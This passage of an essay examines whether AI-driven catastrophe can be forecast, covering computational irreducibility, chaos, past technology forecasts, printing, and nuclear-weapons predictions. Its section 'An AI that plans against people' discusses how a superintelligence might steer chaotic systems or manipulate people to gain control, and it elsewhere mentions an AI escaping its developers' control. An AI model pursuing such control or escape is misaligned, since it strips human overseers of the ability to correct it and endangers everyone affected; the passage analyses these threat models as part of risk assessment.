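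The figure of 240 overstates how predictable automata are, because many of the 256 rules were simple to begin with and some of the coarser descriptions are hardly simpler than the originals. Rule 110 matters most here because it can carry out any computation that any computer can, so no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could only reduce its 64 possible blocks to 63. They also found a drastic simplification that colours one string of five cells black and every other block white. That string can never appear after the first row, so all later blocks are white. This forecast is certain to be right, but it only rules out something impossible. They had more success with a 14-colour automaton that can also carry out any computation, where the coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

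Rule 184 is closer to social life because it models cars on a one-lane road. A car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of spaces and counted the cars in each pair, which gave them a rule that describes empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking individual cars. For longer blocks, the count was not enough, and they had to distinguish between some blocks with the same number of cars. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes more generally that successful prediction may depend simply on finding the right level of description.

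However, forecasters cannot choose that level freely. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the system determines which groupings work, and the observer can only choose among those. Human survival may not be one of the features that follow a simple rule, even though we care about it.

However, their demand for an exact rule is stricter than most forecasters need. Even rule 30, for which they found none, is roughly regular. The online encyclopaedia MathWorld gives the number of black cells in successive rows as 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12, 7 and so on, and notes that the number at step n stays very close to n. Anyone can therefore estimate that about a million cells are black at step one million, without being able to say which ones.

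### How precise a forecast has to be

In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that, in general, irreducibility rules out only predictions held to the highest standard. Wolfram never defined irreducibility precisely, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several possible meanings.

The reading closest to Wolfram's own words relies on the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no single method can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. The proof still allows different methods to succeed on large groups of cases, and scientists never expected one method to predict everything.

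Other readings concern how fast the work grows as the forecast reaches further ahead. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. One program adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. A second doubles the total n times, and a third calculates 2ⁿ directly in even fewer steps. These comparisons describe what happens as n grows without limit. Over a limited period, a method that is worse in the long run can finish first, so a proof about the long run doesn't settle whether anyone can predict the next ten generations. A good approximation may also be quick when an exact answer would take too long.

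He then argues that predictions can be better or worse, rather than simply possible or impossible. One common measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened each day, then averages the daily totals. Zero is perfect and two is the worst possible score. Suppose it rains on all ten days, and two forecasters both expect rain on the same six days and no rain on the other four. If one is always 60% confident and the other always 90%, they score 0.48 and 0.66. Someone who gave rain a 50% chance every day would score 0.50. The cautious forecaster therefore does slightly better than someone with no information, while the bold one would have done better by saying 50% every day.

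Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument answers the claim that AI forecasts are bound to fail because society is irreducible. It doesn't show that any particular forecast is good, so forecasters still have to demonstrate some skill.

### Chaos

Irreducibility would limit even a forecaster with perfect information. Chaos limits forecasters with imperfect information, however fast their computers are. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e and tolerates an error E stays useful for

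T = d × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately then adds about ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring it a million times more accurately adds only 40. Real improvements would probably buy less, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, puts the present limit for weather forecasts at about ten days. After that, simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical record for the same place. But averages can remain predictable long after the details stop being so. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. Nobody could follow one of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules past a few collisions, but a cheap thermometer measures their combined effect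 well. Similarly, nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2040, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

How quickly errors double matters far more than whether a system is chaotic. If errors about a society doubled every two days, no forecast could reach next year. With a doubling time of ten years, errors would grow only about 170-fold by 2100, which might be tolerable for a question that needs only a rough answer. A whole society probably has no single doubling time, since share prices and birth rates change at very different speeds.

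### Climate and weather in a civilisation

A feature of a civilisation resembles climate if small differences in starting conditions stop affecting it over time. This usually happens because the feature averages over many separate choices, or because something that changes slowly constrains it. The spread of cities was like this because millions of households chose separately, and few would travel much more than an hour to work. The share of firms that use a cheap and reliable technology is probably similar. Other features are more like weather because they depend on a few people or a single moment. Examples include which company first builds a powerful AI system, who is in office at the time, and whether an early accident leads to a law.

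We can't rerun history with small changes to tell them apart, so we have to use rough substitutes. We can compare countries. If countries with very different leaders and laws end up alike in some respect, those differences probably matter little to it. We can also run a model of society many times from slightly different starting points and see whether the results stay close, although this tests the model more than the world. A record of forecasts made one, five and twenty years ahead would be better evidence. Meteorologists found the limit of weather forecasting by checking how far ahead their forecasts still beat historical averages, and forecasters of social change could do the same.

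None of these methods works well for human survival, because we have no other civilisation to compare ours with. Survival might still be predictable in the way climate is if many different paths lead to the same end, as some people claim about AI. But Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the averages become unpredictable. In the first kind, the pattern of behaviour keeps changing unpredictably. Transformative AI would by definition change how society works, so averages from before its arrival may be a poor guide to what comes after. In the second kind, the system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts.

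We can picture this second kind as a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys, one for survival and one for catastrophe. When the ball is deep inside either valley, we can predict that it will stay there, even though its exact path is hard to predict. Near the ridge between them, a tiny push can determine which valley it ends up in. Someone who knew all about AI might be able to say which way it pushes and how hard. To predict the outcome, they would also need to know how close society already was to the ridge, which depends on its institutions, other technologies and politics.

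### An AI that plans against people

If these limits apply to everyone, they also apply to an AI system that plans against people. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then tested how well it could continue new patterns. It predicted the simple parts well but was often only "vaguely right" on the complicated parts, and after one small mistake the rest of the prediction got steadily worse. The network was tiny by the standards of present AI systems, and a larger one might do better, but Wolfram argues that no network could do well on everything without running the automaton's rule.

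Heninger and Johnson apply the same idea to a superintelligence, which they define as a system with as much intelligence and computing power as physics allows. It would still have to measure the world, and its measurements would contain errors. Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, so parts of human behaviour may be impossible for anyone to predict. They suggest that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They add that the whole brain may or may not be chaotic in the relevant way.

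Several commenters replied that intelligence is mostly about steering events rather than predicting them. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they can build roofs to protect themselves from it. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without being able to predict its path. Others observed that con artists manipulate people very successfully without any theory of the brain.

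In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern makes a related argument against people who think hard problems will keep AI weak. One of them, the technologist Ramez Naam, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. There would therefore be no runaway improvement.

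Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replies that such arguments confuse exact solutions with useful ones. Finding the shortest tour of a large set of cities is a hard problem, but programs have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An AI may also have far more computing power than its rivals, and small advantages can add up. The AI can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put markers on the floor so that robots never get lost. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict whatever is stable and control whatever is not.

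Heninger and Johnson are right that there is a ceiling on foresight, and Gwern is right that an AI could forecast far better than humans without coming close to it. How much this ceiling reduces the risk depends on whether an AI would need long-range foresight to do harm. Suppose errors double every two days, or grow by about 41% a day. A planner who checks the situation every day and halves the error each time can stay on course indefinitely with a forecast that is good for only a day. But this requires constant access to the system. One commenter noted that a controller who loses touch with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, and that other people steering it can cancel out small pushes. The limits on prediction would handicap an AI much more if it had to hide or had only one chance to act, unless its plan was so forceful that the details hardly mattered.

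Irreducibility therefore offers little reassurance. Someone who dismisses forecasts of catastrophe because society is unpredictable cannot use the same argument to predict that an AI's plans will fail, since that outcome also depends on society.

Wolfram also discussed irreducibility in public in November 2024 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The recording, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), lasts more than four hours and centres on Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI systems may develop goals that conflict with human values. Its chapter on irreducibility and probabilistic prediction takes less than four minutes, though a later one on safety and predictability in complex systems takes about twenty. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a listener's blog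 post, described the conversation as long and rambling but said that the two had found common ground by the fourth hour. Another listener complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility when Yudkowsky's argument didn't seem to depend on it.

The complaint is partly fair. Yudkowsky was making a coarse claim about where powerful systems with the wrong goals would lead, and irreducibility rules out only an exact account of how they would get there. But irreducibility does matter for safety. If an AI system's behaviour is irreducible, even someone who knew exactly how it was built would have to run it to learn some of what it will do.

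## The printing press and the record of technology forecasts

Another argument against forecasting AI's effects comes from the history of technology. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He argues that people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting the longer term. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, by which he means treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely.

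Cowen also argues that people who reason about AI from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, because destruction is simpler to describe than a future in which everything works together. That may well happen, and it is a reason to discount long arguments for doom, but we still don't know what probability to use instead.

He concludes that the United States should press ahead with AI. Most living Americans have known only relative safety and no radical technological change, and he thinks that period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. But his argument depends on several long-range forecasts of his own. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he thinks it can help with other existential risks and may prolong American dominance. Two years later, *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) offered the prospect of unprecedented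 flourishing, along with a crisis about what it is to be a person. These are coarse forecasts of what one technology will do to a society, and if the future is too open for anyone to forecast extinction, it is too open to forecast flourishing as well.

### What people expected of printing

Cowen gives no evidence about what people expected in the fifteenth century, though some people did make predictions. Gutenberg finished his Bible in Mainz in about 1455. In the 1470s the friar and scribe Filippo de Strata urged the doge of Venice to restrain the printers, arguing that cheap books would corrupt the young. In 1486 the archbishop of Mainz, Berthold von Henneberg, forbade anyone to print German translations of religious and learned works without approval, because he feared that lay readers would misunderstand them. In 1492 the abbot Johannes Trithemius told monks to go on copying by hand.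 He thought parchment would last a thousand years and a printed paper book perhaps two hundred.

Surviving books show that Trithemius was wrong about paper. Berthold did much better, foreseeing that printing would put religious texts into the hands of people the Church could not supervise. Thirty-one years after his edict, Martin Luther's pamphlets began to do the damage he feared. He did not foresee Luther, a permanent split in the Church or a century of religious wars. So some people roughly foresaw one large effect of printing but none of the details, though we might not remember Berthold's worry if the Reformation had failed.

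Economic historians have since measured some of the effects. Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 percentage points more over the next century than otherwise similar cities. Jared Rubin found that such cities were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers chose promising cities, which would distort a simple comparison, so both economists used a city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. Early printers learned the trade in Mainz and spread outwards, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. The method works only if distance from Mainz did not affect growth or religion in some other way, which is hard to rule out for religion because the Reformation also began in Germany.

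Nobody in 1455 could have calculated these figures, and they hold only for Europe. Printers in China and Korea had used movable type long before Gutenberg, and nothing like the Reformation followed. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslims did not open a press for Turkish books until the 1720s. To forecast the Reformation, even someone who understood the press perfectly would have needed to know about the sale of indulgences, the quarrels between German princes and Rome, and who would protect a heretic. Berthold knew about the press and a great deal about the Church, and he needed both to make his forecast. His case counts against Cowen's claim that foresight was impossible, but it supports the narrower claim that knowledge of a technology is not enough to forecast its effects.

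### Ignorance and safety

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax.

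Alexander then considers how Cowen could get from uncertainty to a low probability. One way is to list a hundred possible outcomes, such as the aliens being peaceful, scientists, missionaries, or long dead, and give each 1%. But anyone who thinks up another hundred harmless outcomes can halve the chance of disaster without learning anything about the ship. Another way is to use a base rate, though the result also depends on the reference class. A hundred major inventions have not killed everybody, but Alexander points out that an opponent could instead count cases in which a more intelligent species replaced an earlier one, and get a rate near 100%.

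This is a good answer to anyone who treats ignorance as safety, but Cowen didn't go quite that far. He supports work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it. Alexander's own rule, that we should give a statement a 50% chance if we know nothing about it, is also questionable. For example, the statements that AI causes extinction, that AI makes everyone rich, and that AI changes little can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. The rule's results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the same objection Alexander made to the list of starship stories.

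Alexander estimates that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction. He says he reached this number by thinking about the question at length, and it doesn't come from that rule. Cowen could fairly reply that he distrusts this kind of thinking.

A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* made a different objection, that Cowen uses the difficulty of predicting long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about immediate ones. An engineer can say that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. That is true, and the same reasoning would defend a forecast that a particular AI system will escape its developers' control. But a forecast of extinction must also predict what happens after the escape, and whether that can be done depends on whether anyone has predicted such things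 successfully before.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His main finding, reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was that it is difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

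Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 gave no standard for reliability. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Even when forecasts can be scored, the scores mean little without a baseline, because forecasters can score well by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years.

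Some of the forecasts precise enough to check were good. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion for the same year, and it was about 6.1 billion. Both quantities are the combined result of billions of people's choices, and both change slowly.

Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoid most of these problems. But when Tetlock published his main results in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts in them had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had. In 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues reported that, in the longer forecasts, specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would seek nuclear weapons but not which borders would move.

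### Military technology in 2020

The most encouraging result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020, including one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel.

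Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements they felt competent to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A technology counted as available if any advanced country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one in the field, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a prevailing mark, giving more weight to those who knew the field best. The average was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for statements about sensing, computing and communications, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

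Kott and Perconti summarise three earlier studies, which give very different figures. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored forecasts that gave a date for a technology. Albright (2002) checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) re-examined 18 scenarios for mental health care that forecasters had judged in 1981.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
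|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The technology arrived close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Albright | 33 | Reviewers judged the forecast correct | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | The scenario did or did not happen, as predicted | 13 of 18 |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | The technology existed by 2020 | Average mark of 0.76 |

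Different scoring rules account for some of the gap between 14% and 0.76. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and its target date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 counted as right if the technology arrived between 2004 and 2016. If it arrived in 1998, the forecast counted as wrong, but it would have counted as right under Kott and Perconti's rule. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 18 mental health scenarios would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty.

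The military score is also somewhat too high. Kott and Perconti dropped the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to assess. Their list also includes contradictory forecasts, and when two forecasts contradict each other, one is likely to be marked correct. One forecast said that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another said that no laser weapons would be available on aircraft or ground vehicles. There is a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone in their sources predicting them, even though an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not foresee. They call this omission perhaps a far more profound limitation than the subjectivity of the marking.

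Kott and Perconti deliberately left out their sources' many predictions about how wars would be fought in 2020, although some struck them as exceptionally prescient. For a forecast about civilisation, this is the most important omission. They also chose not to score how widely armies had adopted a technology, because adoption depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. They wanted to know whether people can forecast what machines will be able to do, and they cautiously concluded that people can.

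Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*, the novel in Kott and Perconti's sample, shows that a writer can forecast technology well and still get the politics wrong. Kott and Perconti praise the "uncanny accuracy" of some of its weapons, and a reader in 1991, when it was published, could have learned a good deal from it about drones. That reader would have learned almost nothing about who would be fighting, since in the novel's 2020 the Soviet Union still exists and American soldiers fight in Central Asia against forces armed by Japan. Peters was writing an adventure story, so it would be unfair to fault him for this.

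### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought seriously about the distant future, chosen so that nobody could accuse him of picking them because they were right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to assess predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Its researchers spent about eight weeks on 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' published nonfiction, and judged whether each prediction they found had come true.

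Karnofsky reported the outcome on his blog, Cold Takes, under the title *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He judged Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's poor, and Clarke's somewhere in between. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. There is no clear standard for "fine", since nobody recorded what an ordinary well-read person would have predicted in 1964. Readers have also argued about whether particular predictions came true, which is hard to avoid when the predictions come from popular essays.

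A forecaster's score depends heavily on how strictly the predictions are marked. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil often repeat that 86% of his predictions have come true, but a strict reading of the same list gives 7%. By similarly strict marking, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

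The low scorers tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject, while the better scorers knew a particular field deeply. But the low scorers came from a list of famous futurists, and the better ones came from the marker's memory of people who had done well, so we can't tell whether deep knowledge made the difference. Caplan's score also shows that a good record can depend heavily on easy questions.

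### Devices and their effects

The evidence doesn't establish that people can forecast devices but not their social effects. Kott and Perconti scored only forecasts of devices. Albright and Fye's team compared technologies with one another, and the science-fiction writers' essays mix both kinds of forecast without matching them for difficulty. The population forecast of 1980, which was about society, was more accurate than most forecasts about lasers.

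The better division may be between quantities with a long, steady record and everything else. Albright suggests that the 1967 forecasts about computers did well because costs were already visibly falling and capabilities rising. Population and carbon dioxide also had steady trends, but there is no such trend for the number of civilisations destroyed by a technology. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would ask the same people, about the same technologies, both what would exist in twenty years and how it would affect jobs, cities or governments. The test would also ask for probabilities and compare the forecasts with a simple extrapolation.

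### A famine that did not come

People who doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe often point to earlier forecasts of doom that failed. The best known is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere probably killed a few million people in that decade.

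Ehrlich was broadly right about population, the variable he knew best, which rose worldwide from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 6.1 billion in 2000. But he was wrong about food. Norman Borlaug and other plant breeders had developed short, disease-resistant wheat that could carry much more grain, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting it when his book appeared. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The seeds would have achieved much less without fertiliser, irrigation and the support of the Indian government, which imported seed by the shipload and guaranteed farmers a price. Over the following decades, women almost everywhere also began to have fewer children. Ehrlich gave too little weight to a technology outside his main subject and to the ways governments and families would respond.

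A forecaster who knows AI well and society less well could make the same mistake. But Ehrlich's failure doesn't show that such forecasters are usually too pessimistic. People collect failed predictions because they failed, while warnings that came true, such as those about a new pandemic, go into histories of the event. Warnings that led someone to prevent the harm can look like false alarms afterwards. A fair sample would include every serious warning and reassurance made at a given time, chosen before anyone looked at the results.

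### Which history to compare AI with

Someone who distrusts all these records still has to compare AI with something. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the choice of comparison rests mostly on beliefs about history rather than on technical knowledge. They divide writers on AI into two camps. "Transformationalists" think AI will inevitably (the strong version) or probably (the weak version) match human intelligence and change society profoundly. "Skeptics" doubt this. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead.

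The camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much of history to draw on, and whether technical progress is speeding up. A forecast by the historian Henry Adams shows how much can depend on the last two. In the 1900s he treated the rate at which coal output doubled as a law of all progress and concluded that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's later version is based on computer chips. He grants that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The physicist Theodore Modis, his most persistent critic, thinks the whole process is one large S-curve.

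Forecasters often can't settle such a dispute from the data in time. Suppose an exponential curve matches the start of the S-curve used earlier for the spread of automation. The exponential is only 1% higher when the S-curve has reached a hundredth of its ceiling, 11% higher at a tenth, and twice as high at half. Forecasters who see only the early part can easily choose the wrong curve, and even those who rightly expect a ceiling may put it in the wrong place. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would level off at about 72% of people. In the United States it has since passed 90%.

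Economists usually look at shorter periods and find less acceleration. Fisher and Severini cite work by Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a society would have to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year to keep producing ideas at the same rate. This history supports the skeptics only if we assume that AI will not do much of the research itself. If AI systems could do research too, and their numbers doubled every year, the decline in productivity would matter far less, unless experiments or some other bottleneck held them back.

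Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have more to prove, because they must defend a position on all three questions. But Fisher and Severini overstate this when they say that anyone who expects human-level AI soon has to believe in exponential progress, since steady progress would be enough if little remained to be made. They argue more persuasively that companies and governments that think powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it, which makes it more likely to arrive. Their subject is whether AI will transform society at all, so even accepting all their arguments would not give us an estimate of the danger.

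In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explicitly chose electricity and the internet as the reference class for AI, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Their main evidence is how slowly such technologies spread. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations and laws can adapt, which would leave people time to notice and correct problems.

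Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then much else within a few years, think this is the wrong reference class. They argue that doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise, and that an AI system as capable as a factory's managers could redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not. This second point depends on AI reaching that level. The reply also answers the argument about organisations better than the one about laws, because politicians can keep laws in force however capable AI becomes.

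In a joint statement published late in 2025, the two groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. This narrows the dispute considerably, but it also means a forecaster must predict what AI will be able to do before choosing which historical precedents to learn from.

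Knowledge of AI could help a forecaster judge how likely AI is to stop being comparable to technologies like electricity. It would help much less in judging the risk of catastrophe if that happened, because that risk depends on how governments, companies and everyone else would respond to machines unlike any they have dealt with before.

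## Nuclear weapons and the forecasts made about them

Forecasts about nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a forecast of sudden catastrophe from one technology. A few scientists understood what the weapon could do years before anyone else, and they and others wrote down what they expected to happen, often with dates. Those dates have passed, so we can check the forecasts against events.

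### What physicists could calculate in 1940

In 1940 many physicists thought an atomic bomb was impossible. That March, Frisch and Peierls wrote *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* to explain to the British government why they disagreed. Natural uranium cannot explode because 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-235. Each uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases about 2.3 neutrons on average, and these can split other nuclei. A large enough lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would therefore explode. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that nobody had yet isolated even a gram of it.

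Frisch and Peierls estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres before hitting a nucleus. They calculated that the smallest explosive sphere would have a radius 0.8 times as long, or 2.1 centimetres, and weigh about 600 grams. But they had to guess how readily neutrons hit nuclei, and according to a note added in 1994, their figure was about three times too high. That made the radius about three times too small and the mass, which grows with the cube of the radius, nearly 30 times too small.

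They also gave a formula for the energy released before the lump blows itself apart:

E = 0.2M (r²/τ²)(√(r/r₀) − 1)

Here M is the mass of the sphere, r is its radius, r₀ is the smallest radius at which it can explode, and τ is the time in which the number of neutrons grows about 2.7 times, which they put at four billionths of a second. For a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, the formula gives an energy equal to that of nearly 10,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons, though it contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

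Frisch and Peierls were roughly right about the explosion but badly underestimated how much uranium it required. At the 100 grams a day they had in mind, producing the uranium would take ten days for a one-kilogram bomb but ten months for one 30 times heavier. They had warned, however, that the critical size was the main uncertainty, and that an experiment could settle it as soon as someone had separated a small amount of uranium-235.

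The Frisch-Peierls memorandum of 1940 predicted that radioactive debris could kill people several miles downwind and make the area deadly for days. Whether this happened depended partly on how people used the bomb, including how high above the ground they detonated it. The Hiroshima bomb exploded almost 600 metres up and left relatively little fallout. In 1954, fallout from an American test near the ground made the whole crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill about 130 kilometres away.

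Frisch and Peierls said they did not feel competent to judge the bomb's strategic value, but they made forecasts about it. They thought no shelter would work on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another. Nuclear states have relied on such threats ever since. Frisch and Peierls also thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians, but in 1945 the British government agreed to its use on Japan.

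### Forecasting an arms race

In *The Franck Report* (June 1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues urged the American government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was building the bomb, and feared that a surprise attack would ruin any chance of international control. Without control, they expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated. Their report contains several forecasts precise enough to check.

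| Forecast | What happened | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 | What foreign scientists knew |
| They might draw level in eight to ten years | The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, but had fewer weapons than the United States until the late 1970s | What foreign scientists knew, and industrial strength |
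| In ten years, one bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT | The first test did so five weeks later, and a 1954 test reached 15 million tons | Physics and engineering |
| Once Americans understand the bomb, they will support all attempts to prevent its use | In August 1945, 85% told the pollsters Gallup that they approved of its use on Japan | A guess about behaviour |
| An arms race is likely to lead to war | No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 | Reasoning about rival states |

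Franck and colleagues' forecast about the Soviet bomb was very good for its time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Franck and colleagues had already written that a country with a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to have no large deposits. They also knew that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, observed that the Soviet Union had needed "almost exactly four years after Hiroshima". Spying probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but Franck and colleagues would have been much closer than Groves even without it.

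The only fact from physics that this forecast needed was that nature works the same way everywhere, so competent scientists elsewhere could repeat the discovery. The rest came from knowledge of foreign laboratories and geology, and from the general argument that no great power would let a rival be the only one with such a weapon. Knowledge of the bomb alone would not have been enough to predict the dates.

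The Franck Report was less accurate about defence. It held that nuclear war favoured the attacker so heavily that an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first, and that without an international agreement the only protection was to scatter American cities and factories. It gave too little weight to the counter-threat that Frisch and Peierls had recommended. From 1960, submarines carrying nuclear missiles made it very hard to destroy all of a rival's weapons in one attack, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers found the report's recommendations unpersuasive. Talks on international control failed after the war, and the arms race went ahead much as the report had warned.

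### How many countries would have the bomb

By 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons. On 21 March that year, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten countries with nuclear weapons by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear powers.

In 1970 there were five declared nuclear powers, plus Israel, which almost certainly had the bomb but has never admitted it. India tested a device in 1974. Today there are nine nuclear states, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

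Kennedy's prediction was conditional, though people often count it as a failed one. He said the number might grow "unless we are successful" in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all tests except those underground. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1970, and American governments promised to defend allies and pressed some of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, to stop working on a bomb. A warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts, so we can't say how many countries would have had nuclear weapons without these efforts.

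Kennedy's figures were a reasonable guess at how many countries would be able to build a bomb, but far fewer decided they wanted one. Sweden, for example, had a serious programme and gave it up, partly because its leaders concluded that a bomb would make the country a target. Someone who knew only about reactors and uranium could have predicted that Sweden would be able to build a bomb, but not whether it would.

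### Snow's certainty

The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a British official, went further in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He presented the choice as an "either-or". An agreement to stop tests and then limit weapons would carry some risk. Without an agreement, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and within ten years some of those bombs would go off, an outcome he called a certainty.

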